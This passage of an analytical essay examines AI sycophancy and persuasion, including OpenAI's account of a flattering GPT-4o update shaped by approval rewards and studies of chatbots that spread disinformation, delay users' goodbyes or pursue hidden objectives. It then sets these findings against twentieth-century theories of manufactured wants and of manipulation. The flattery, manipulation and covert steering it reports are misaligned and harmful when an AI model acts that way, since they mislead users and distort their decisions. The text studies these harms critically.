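In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes concerned the chatbot's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Raising the weight on thumbs in the bakery example has the same effect. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence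 that it did so broadly.

The update passed OpenAI's checks. The model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Although staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

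The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because, like part of the training, it relied on approval. A model that had learned to win approval in training was therefore likely to do well in the test too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good.

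In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But if the reward depended on satisfaction over several months, the chatbot could also increase its reward by changing what satisfies people. Long-horizon recommenders have the same incentive.

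If OpenAI's account is right, the model learned to flatter during training. The company chose the signals and their weights, but its published guidelines discourage sycophancy, and nothing in either statement suggests that anyone wanted a flattering model. People at OpenAI did, however, decide to release the model despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish tests of the model with each signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

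### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company can also train a model to sell products or win votes, where false claims may help. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of training on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

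Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems. These are the rates before and after training with the second method:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
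| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The rates rose in nine of the ten comparisons. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter, even though training made those posts more popular. Some of the errors were small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

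Both models had instructions to stay truthful, so the false claims were learned, but the researchers set the goal of winning sales or votes. The paper's title suggests that the models traded honesty for success, which fits most but not all of the results. With the first training method, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training may sometimes just produce more vivid writing with more invented details, whether or not they help sell anything.

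El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable substitute for real buyers. The test didn't cover votes or social media, and it didn't show whether the false claims were what persuaded people.

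### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply.

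Five of the apps gave manipulative replies, in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to make the user feel she was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that the chatbot would suffer without her, hinted at something she would miss, or described the chatbot physically stopping her from going. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

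To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral reply stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other manipulative replies also kept people talking longer than the neutral one.

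The hint about one more thing worked through curiosity, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each type of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after one of these replies. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, though a platform that measured engagement would count those messages as a success.

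In a further experiment, hinting at one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and said how they would react. Clingy or coercive replies made them more inclined to give up the app, but the hint did not. A company that judged its tactics by complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove the hint, which was the most effective one.

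The cause of this behaviour is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish reflects design intent, meaning what each app's developers wanted it to do. That is possible, but the audit recorded only the replies. An engineer may have instructed the chatbot to keep users talking, or training on engagement may have rewarded replies that delayed a goodbye. The model may also have learned clingy dialogue from fiction, or followed a character description written by another user. Flourish could differ from the other apps in any of these ways. To find out, researchers would need each app's instructions and training signals, and ideally its model before and after any training on engagement.

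### How persuasive are chatbots?

In the largest experiments on persuasion, researchers tell or train chatbots to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions as much as 27%. These gains were larger than those from tailoring arguments to each person or using a bigger model.

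The team also checked 466,769 factual claims the chatbots had made. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The chatbots were instructed to persuade, but the loss of accuracy seems to have been a side effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared chatbots with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a chatbot, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

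| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | Chatbots' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

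The first four leads come from an estimate that combines the three experiments, while the last compares the coached debaters with the chatbots in their own experiment. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and competed for a £1,000 top prize. The coaching also showed them what a chatbot would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the chatbots.

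Speed seems to explain much of the difference. The chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human speed and length, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number closely predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was. But the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

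The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Persuasive chatbots are not always inaccurate, since some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. However, if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, training a model to persuade does little to keep it accurate.

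### What remained months later

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbot raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The chatbot was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

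In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from all four experiments. Five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

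A single conversation therefore left a small but lasting change in what people said they supported. As with the political priorities on X, a change of belief could explain this, especially since the conversations were full of factual claims. The follow-up also doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for a companion chatbot that someone talks to every night than for one they talk to once in a paid survey.

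### Assistants with hidden objectives

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which other researchers gave chatbots an aim and hid it from the people asking for advice. Sabour and colleagues found that these chatbots could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use. Shen and colleagues found measurable short-term changes in people's beliefs after everyday conversations with such chatbots. These results concern immediate effects, so they don't show how long the influence lasted.

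These chatbots were given a particular aim, but no one had to tell them how to pursue it. Smith and colleagues cite other work in which researchers told language models only to persuade, and the models used flattery, emotional appeals and false claims of authority. A company that asks a chatbot to persuade could therefore get manipulative tactics it neither requested nor expected.

Smith and colleagues tested a possible defence in an experiment with 488 people, who all asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that identified manipulative tactics and the incentive behind them during the conversation, and explained how the tactics worked. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

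The researchers had written the hidden objective themselves, so the interface had a specific objective to reveal. Flattery that a chatbot had learned from ratings would be harder to expose, because there might be no objective behind it beyond the user's approval. The experiment also doesn't show how well such warnings would work in a company's own product, since the company would have to choose to display them.

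### Laboratory attention and helpful persuasion

Most of the persuasion experiments used online participants who had agreed to read and reply. Outside a paid study, a campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas a message from a friend can be unusually effective, so the experiments may underestimate how persuasive people can be with those they know.

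Companion apps and general chatbots don't have the same problem getting people's attention, because users start the conversations themselves. But users usually come for company, advice or help with a task, so results from paid debates about policy may not apply to them. Recognising a chatbot might also make people warier, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

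Persuasion can also help people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs, though in other experiments chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness. A chatbot that gives accurate reasons and leaves the decision to the user is acting much like a brother who shows his sister how many hours she spends on her phone.

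She can easily check his figure, but participants in the political experiments had little time to check what the chatbot told them. They received around 37 factual claims in about 14 minutes of conversation, or roughly 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply.

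## Theories of mass culture and manufactured wants

Long before feeds and chatbots existed, twentieth-century critics of cinema, radio, television and advertising accused companies of creating the wants they satisfied. Writers disagreed about whether anyone had planned this. Edward Bernays and Vance Packard attributed it to professionals who set out to engineer desire. Theodor Adorno, Max Horkheimer, Herbert Marcuse, John Kenneth Galbraith and Dallas Smythe attributed it mainly to the economic system, in which companies each pursuing their own sales can push people's wants in the same direction.

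### Professionals who engineer desire

Bernays, an American publicist and nephew of Sigmund Freud, proudly described his methods in *Propaganda* (1928). In his example of how to sell pianos without asking anyone to buy one, a publicist organises an exhibition of music rooms by well-known decorators and invites a famous violinist and a society hostess to the opening. Their presence makes music rooms fashionable, and architects start to include them in their plans. A family with a music room then thinks of buying a piano and believes the idea was its own.

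Packard, a journalist, reported similar work as a scandal in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). Advertisers had hired psychologists to find motives that customers would not admit or did not know they had. In one case, the consultant Ernest Dichter studied why men came into showrooms to look at convertibles and then bought saloons. Dichter argued that they saw the convertible as a mistress and the saloon as a wife.

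The persuaders in both books choose their methods to produce a particular effect on the public, so their intent is clear. The evidence that the methods worked is much weaker, because most of it comes from the people who sold them. A publicist wins clients by claiming that he can create demand, whether or not he can. Packard devoted a chapter to doubts about the methods, but readers mostly remembered the success stories.

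### The circle of need

Adorno and Horkheimer were German philosophers who had fled the Nazis and were living in the United States when they wrote *The Culture Industry* (1944). They used "culture industry" to mean the commercial mass production of culture. Adorno later recalled in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* that their drafts had said "mass culture", which they dropped because it suggested a culture that arose spontaneously from the masses.

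Adorno and Horkheimer describe how the film industry defends itself. Studios say they have to supply similar goods in many places because millions of people go to the cinema, and that the standards for these goods originally came from what audiences wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer reply that supply also shapes what audiences want. People get used to a kind of film, studios cite their liking for it as a reason to make more, and people get still more used to it. They call this the "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". The need is retroactive because it appears after the product, yet studios cite it as the reason for making the product.

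Horkheimer and Adorno accept that studios follow their audiences, and note that shortly before the First World War the film industry reorganised itself around the public's needs as the box office recorded them. But they add that the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". Producers also distrust any script that isn't based on a bestseller, so audiences rarely get to choose something untried.

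Much of Adorno and Horkheimer's argument is a claim about how supply changes taste. In an invented example, a town's only cinema gives nine of its ten weekly screenings to musicals and one to a western, and every screening sells 100 tickets. Musicals account for 900 of the 1,000 tickets, so a careless manager might drop the western, although the audience has shown no preference. A manager who compared sales per screening would avoid this mistake. But if Adorno and Horkheimer are right, a few years of this schedule would teach people to prefer musicals, and then even the careful manager would drop the western. That could well happen, but their essay relies on observation and argument and doesn't measure anyone's taste before and after.

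In "The Culture Industry", Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno describe the consumer as the object of that industry, something it works on. The telephone lets people answer back, whereas radio turns everyone into a listener to the same programmes. Market researchers divide the public by income into coloured areas on a chart, and companies make films and magazines for each group. Someone who picks the magazine made for his income group thinks he has chosen freely, but the company has already classified him.

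Adorno and Horkheimer are ambivalent about whether anyone plans this. They refer to the hidden purposes of company directors, and to executives' determination to approve nothing that departs from their own rules. But they also say that film companies depend on the banks and broadcasters on the electrical industry, and that commercial agencies only appear to control a process that society forces on them. Parts of the essay support reading it as a story about scheming executives, but most of its argument would hold even if every executive were sincere.

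### Standard songs with individual touches

In *On Popular Music* (1941), written with George Simpson's help, Adorno explains how a standard can emerge without a planner. The chorus of a hit song at the time had 32 bars and a range of an octave and one note. Car makers standardise because varied parts cost more. But songwriters still worked by hand, and an unusual song cost no more to write than a typical one, so Adorno looked for another cause.

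Adorno traced standard song patterns to imitation. When a song succeeded, hundreds of others copied it, and the patterns that sold best became standards. Large agencies then gained control of promotion and enforced these standards, so songs that broke them no longer reached the public. Such standards can emerge without anyone intending them, through a process that resembles a series of A/B tests run by rival songwriters, but enforcing them requires a few companies with the power to exclude songs. In *A Social Critique of Radio Music* (1945), Adorno traced the underlying pressure to the late eighteenth century, when musicians lost their aristocratic patrons and had to sell their work or rebel against the market.

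Listeners also help set the standard. They want music that is striking enough to hold their attention but still sounds natural, which for Americans meant close to the nursery rhymes and hymns of their childhood. Songwriters meet both demands by adding distinctive details to a familiar frame. Adorno calls this pseudo-individualisation, giving mass-produced culture an appearance of free choice while the underlying pattern stays the same. His main example is the jazz break, a short passage in which a player seems to improvise freely. He says the harmony underneath leaves so few options that the break is a disguised cadence, the stock formula that ends a phrase.

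Many scholars have dismissed Adorno as a snob, and jazz musicians would have good reason to object to his views on popular music. *Adorno and the political economy of communication* describes how researchers in cultural studies turned away from his work as elitist, and how others have recently begun to rehabilitate it. Adorno judged songs by whether each detail depends on the whole, as it does in a Beethoven symphony. *Dialectic of Pop* proposes instead that pop is its own art form, with a distinct way of making works out of sound. If so, pop songs should not be judged by the standard of a Beethoven symphony.

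Adorno pointed out that early Viennese classical works are rhythmically simpler than stock jazz arrangements, so he wasn't simply calling popular music crude. He and Horkheimer also admitted that serious art had kept its purity by excluding the lower classes. Their talk of deceived and helpless masses is harder to defend against the charge of elitism. But that charge concerns the quality of the music and the respect due to its audience, and has little bearing on whether the industry shaped what listeners expected. Someone can think Duke Ellington was a great composer and still accept that record companies copied hits until listeners came to expect them.

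### True and false needs

Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, distinguishes true needs from false ones to explain what could be wrong with an industry teaching people to want things they then enjoy. False needs are those that particular social interests impose on people in order to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. For Marcuse, they include most ordinary needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. He holds that only the needs for food, clothing and housing, at the level a society can provide, have an unqualified claim to be met.

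On this definition, a person may sincerely feel a false need and enjoy satisfying it. A woman who says she loves gossip clips may be describing her taste accurately, but Marcuse would ask whether it stops her from noticing that she and others could live with less drudgery.

Marcuse says that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but that their answer counts only once they are free to give it, because it isn't their own as long as others indoctrinate them. He also says that no tribunal has the right to decide for them. So nobody can judge until society has changed, and people who are content with their needs have little reason to change it. Marcuse acknowledges this difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

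Marcuse also anticipates the objection that he overrates the media. He replies that people have already been conditioned by the time they turn on a television. This may be true, but it removes an obvious test. If people gave up television for a year and kept all their wants, a critic would conclude that television hadn't produced those wants, but Marcuse could say that the rest of society had.

Adorno had the same dispute with American researchers while working under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld on a radio research project that collected listeners' reactions to programmes. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, spontaneity was one of his main disagreements with the group, because he thought earlier experience had already shaped the reactions that others called spontaneous. A survey of how much someone likes a song can't show how she would have reacted if she had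 grown up with different music.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea tested part of the claim in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012) by comparing areas of Brazil that the television network Globo reached at different times between the 1960s and the 1990s. More than 90% of the younger female leads in Globo's soap operas had one child or none. After Globo arrived in an area, women there became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. This suggests that mass entertainment can affect a want as important as how many children to have, across a whole population. It doesn't suggest that the new want was false, and many of the women may have seen smaller families as a liberation.

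Whether a need is false is therefore much harder to test than where it came from. A more modest approach is to ask people whether they endorse their own wants. The smartphone users who set limits on themselves in Allcott and colleagues' experiment evidently didn't endorse all of theirs. Marcuse would not take people's endorsement as final, since a society that shapes what people want can also shape what they wish they wanted. But even on his view, people's rejection of their own wants is useful evidence, and collecting it doesn't require anyone else to judge which needs are false.

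### The dependence effect and Hayek's reply

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the American economist Galbraith (1958) challenges the belief that rich countries urgently need to produce more. He argues that as a society gets richer, production increasingly creates the wants that it satisfies. This happens passively when people want what they see their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising. American companies spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, according to a later edition of the book.

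Galbraith argues that we can no longer assume people are better off when production rises, because the extra output may only be meeting extra wants. Suppose a family wants ten things and can afford eight. Production grows until the family can afford twelve, but advertisements and the neighbours' purchases have raised its wants to fourteen, so it is still two short.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons afflict each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons simply arrive, it makes sense to find him the goods. If he raised them himself, and buying the goods only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith accepts that a want with a frivolous or even immoral origin can still deserve to be met. He objects to defending production on the grounds that it meets wants when that production created them.

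But Galbraith also claims that a want which advertising can create is not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked this inference in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agrees that producers and neighbours teach us most of what we want, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But no one wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. If learned wants were unimportant, all of literature would be unimportant too, and a teacher who gave her pupils a love of poetry would have done nothing worthwhile.

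Hayek seems right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its value, contrary to what Galbraith's remark about the hungry man implies. But his reply doesn't refute Galbraith's more careful claim. A teacher can defend a love of poetry by explaining what poetry adds to a life. If a soap company's advertising produced the demand for its soap, the company can't defend its output by pointing to that demand, and has to show some other benefit.

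Hayek's second objection to Galbraith is that no producer can determine what consumers want, because rival producers, the example of other people and other influences also affect them. The "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers are only one part of the environment that shapes wants, and each consumer can still choose among the competing offers. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine wants.

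Advertisers can still shape wants collectively without coordinating. Suppose ten companies sell soap. Each advertises its brand as better than the other nine, and these messages largely cancel out. But all ten also suggest that it is shameful to smell of sweat, and nobody pays to advertise the opposite view. After some years, people may wash twice as often without caring which brand they buy. None of the companies planned this or could have done it alone. Hayek's argument is strong for the choice between brands but weaker for a want that every producer gains by encouraging.

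### Stable tastes

George Stigler and Gary Becker, two Chicago economists, doubted that advertising changes wants at all. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour in other ways. Their model of music is:

M = f(t, S)

M is how much a person gets out of music, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her accumulated experience of music, called consumption capital. Listening adds to S, and a higher S makes each later hour more rewarding.

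Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3, while an hour of television gives either of them 2. The beginner will watch television, but if a friend takes her to enough operas, she will start to choose opera. Most people would say her taste had changed, but Stigler and Becker would say she always wanted the most enjoyable evening and has become better at enjoying opera. They respond similarly to Galbraith's claim that advertising creates desires, answering that it changes what consumers know, or think they know, about a product.

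Stigler and Becker's warning against explaining behaviour by changes in taste is useful, because that explanation can be given for any change in behaviour. Della Lena and colleagues' model of a consumer who gradually learns her own fixed tastes shows how much can be explained without it. But an economist can also redescribe almost any change as new knowledge or new capital, so the assumption of stable tastes is about as hard to refute as Marcuse's false needs. The assumption doesn't clear advertisers either, since a company that teaches people false beliefs about its product misleads them even if their tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker's model also allows for harmful habits, such as heroin use, in which past consumption makes each later dose less rewarding.

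### The audience as a product

Smythe, a Canadian communications scholar, thought that Galbraith and the Marxists had both put too much weight on psychology. In *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism*, Smythe (1977) argues that advertisers buy audiences from television stations, specified by size, age, sex, income, home ownership and so on. Companies such as A.C. Nielsen check that the stations have delivered them. Smythe compares the programmes to the free lunch in an old saloon, which brought customers in and put them in the mood to buy drinks. In his account, viewers do unpaid work for advertisers by learning which brands to buy.

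Smythe says the media have no "black box" that dispenses psychological manipulation. His theory works without one, because advertising prices can determine which programmes survive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a channel has one programme about living on less money and another about redecorating, each with a million viewers. Advertisers pay £2 per thousand viewers for the first and £8 for the second, so a slot earns £2,000 during the first and £8,000 during the second. A manager with no views on consumerism will replace the first with something more like the second. If managers at other channels face the same prices, television will come to encourage redecorating.

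Murdock (1978), in *Blindspots about Western Marxism*, welcomed Smythe's attention to economics but objected to his treating North America as the model for everywhere else. European broadcasting was much less dependent on advertising at the time. Cinema audiences and record buyers also paid directly for what they got, yet Adorno had found plenty of standardisation in films and records. Jhally (1982), in *Probing the Blindspot*, thought the idea of the audience as a commodity needed more theoretical work before anyone could defend it. The claim that watching television is work seems the weakest part of the argument. Viewers get no wage and can stop when they like, and broadcasters can sell their attention to advertisers whether or not watching counts as labour.

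Advertising prices also explain less than Smythe wanted. He suggests that people who spend their time on their private interests can't use it to overthrow capitalism. Advertisers may welcome that, but none of them would pay more for a slot to achieve it, because every company would benefit, not just the one that paid. The price of a slot can therefore explain a surplus of redecorating programmes, but not why television would make people politically obedient. Adorno, Horkheimer and Marcuse also lack a convincing account of how companies that compete for sales would produce that result.

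### Viewers who disagree

Stuart Hall, a founder of British cultural studies, objected to the assumption that audiences take from a programme what its makers put in. In *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973), he describes three positions a viewer can take. Suppose the news presents a limit on wages as being in the national interest. One viewer accepts this. Another accepts it in general but still thinks her own workplace should strike for better pay, which Hall calls a negotiated reading. A third takes "national interest" to mean "class interest", which he calls an oppositional reading.

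David Morley tested the idea by showing episodes of *Nationwide*, a BBC current affairs programme, to 29 groups of people. In *The "Nationwide" Audience* (1980), he reports that shop stewards rejected much of what they saw, while bank managers largely accepted the programme's political outlook. Many apprentices also accepted it, so class alone did not determine the response. The groups watched together in a research setting, which may have made them more argumentative than they were at home. But the results are hard to reconcile with Adorno and Horkheimer's statement that the product prescribes every reaction.

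However, a viewer can reject a programme's message and still watch the programme every night. The shop steward who shouts at the television is part of the audience that a commercial station sells to advertisers. On a feed, her angry reply would count as engagement and could bring her more posts like the one that angered her. Hall's objection therefore damages theories about what people come to believe much more than theories about how companies capture their time.

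### Zuboff on prediction and control

Shoshana Zuboff has made the best-known attempt to extend this tradition to online platforms. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that Google and later Facebook collected more data about people's behaviour than they needed to improve their services. The companies, she says, used the surplus to predict what people would do and sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. She treats the prediction as the product and users as the source of its raw material, so she rejects the common saying that users are the product, which resembles Smythe's view.

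She then argues that competition drives companies from predicting behaviour to shaping it, because the surest way to predict what someone will do is to make them do it. Her example is Pokémon Go, a mobile game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures. Restaurants and shops paid the game's developer a fee per visit to become places where players would gather, while the players thought they were hunting creatures.

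Zuboff's account combines market pressure with design intent. Companies try to influence people because they face competition, but the executives in her book generally know what they are doing. This view is close to Packard's, and her critics, like his, question the evidence. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow says she takes the advertising industry's boasts about its power too seriously, and that monopoly explains more of the harm.

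Experiments have mostly measured small effects, which supports Doctorow on this point. But even weak influence can be profitable. If an advertisement costs a penny to show and produces one extra sale per thousand showings, at a profit of £20, it earns two pence for every penny spent. Companies would then have reason to buy as many such advertisements as they could.

### What fits feeds and chatbots

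Adorno and Horkheimer's circle closely resembles the training of a recommender, which learns from people's choices among the items it has shown them, so a post it never shows cannot be chosen. The simulations of feedback loops model this circle precisely and show that it can operate without any change in taste, as in the cinema with nine musicals.

Adorno's account of imitation also fits online platforms. People who make videos copy the formats that do well, and the European parties that told Facebook they had turned to negative messages were adapting to its formula in much the same way. A platform has something like the power of the song agencies he described, because a change in its ranking can make a format disappear. Unlike them, it can also abandon its standards overnight. The 32-bar chorus lasted for decades, whereas X has cut its weight on replies by more than half since 2023.

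Music streaming may be an example of pseudo-individualisation. Liz Pelly reports in *Mood Machine* (2025) that Spotify filled many of its playlists for relaxing or concentrating with inexpensive tracks from production companies, often under the names of artists who did not exist. Listeners saw a long list of musicians, but much of the music came from a few suppliers working to a brief. Spotify has denied creating fake artists, although Pelly's main criticism is about the music it bought and promoted. David Hesmondhalgh is more sceptical of such criticism in general, arguing in *Streaming's Effects on Music Culture* (2022) that complaints about bland music and distracted listening repeat old anxieties about mass culture and rest on little evidence about how people listen.

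The biggest difference between recommenders and the radio of the 1940s is that recommenders select different items for different people. Adorno and Horkheimer described programmes that were the same for everyone, and they thought the choice between brands was mostly an illusion. The Netflix estimates and the Spotify podcast experiment both suggest that personal selection makes people's choices less alike than lists of popular titles would.

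A defender of Adorno could answer that two people may get different videos built on one template, with the same opening hook and the same length. A researcher could test this by comparing the form of the videos in many people's feeds as well as their titles, since measures of concentration that count only titles would miss the similarity.

The measured effects are also smaller than these theories suggest. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the industry had moulded people into a uniform type, but the experiment that switched on X's algorithm found only a small shift in political attitudes and none in party loyalty. Marcuse would reply that everyone in the experiment, on either feed, had spent a lifetime in the same commercial culture, so comparing the feeds can't detect that culture's effects. This is a fair point about experiments, and the Brazilian soap operas show that media can slowly change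 whole populations, but it doesn't show that feeds do so.

Feeds also weaken two of Hayek's reassurances. He relied on consumers being able to choose among all the competing offers, and on the example of other people to offset the pressure of any one producer. A feed decides which offers and which people a user sees. She can leave for another app, but if advertising pays for that one too, its owner also profits from keeping her there. As with the ten soap companies, competition between apps may protect her from any single company without reducing the total time she spends on them.

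Chatbots are further from the original theories because they write a new reply for each user and the user can answer back, as callers can in Adorno and Horkheimer's account of the telephone. Theories of deliberate persuasion fit some chatbots directly. A company that gives an assistant a hidden aim is doing what Bernays recommended, although his method required a violinist and an exhibition to make the buyer think the idea was his own.

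Pseudo-individualisation describes the flattering version of GPT-4o better than anything in Bernays does. A woman who asked it about opening a bakery and a man who planned to sell his house and sail around the world might both have read the same praise for their courage, with details about bread and rent in her reply and about boats in his. Each reply would have been new, and neither user could have seen how closely it resembled the other's.

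## Whether manipulation requires intent

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a chatbot that would praise a woman's plan to open a bakery whether or not the plan was good. If a friend had praised it because he hoped to rent her his empty shop, most people would say he had manipulated her. The chatbot's praise could lead her to the same decision without any such scheme. Whether the chatbot manipulated her depends on whether manipulation is defined by the manipulator's intent or by how the influence works.

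### Accounts that require an intention

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential definition of manipulation in 2019. As Carroll and colleagues report it, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

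Suppose a shopping app's marketing team learns that a man buys on impulse when he is tired, and sends him offers late at night without telling him why. This is manipulation under a definition that requires intent. An engineer who adds autoplay to a video app for people who are cooking doesn't manipulate anyone under that definition, even if the feature keeps other viewers up until two in the morning, because she didn't set out to exploit their tiredness.

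Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be covert. He borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which two colleagues compete for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide what he is trying to do. She relapses and loses the promotion. Adams plainly manipulates Wilson, although she knows what he is doing.

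Klenk also objects that under this definition, an attempt doesn't count as manipulation if someone sees through it. He worries that governments would then teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the companies. This objection is weaker than the Wilson case, since a failed attempt to persuade someone isn't persuasion either. Neither point counts against requiring intent, because Adams knows exactly what he wants.

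Robert Noggle's account of manipulation requires an attempt to influence someone, but not secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined manipulative action in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, such as the guilt a son makes his mother feel about a holiday she has earned. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to influence that works by inducing any mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. A woman who means to stop watching at eleven but is still watching at one has made that kind of mistake, and autoplay may have contributed to it. Under the 1996 definition, this would count as manipulation only if someone had been trying to cause it.

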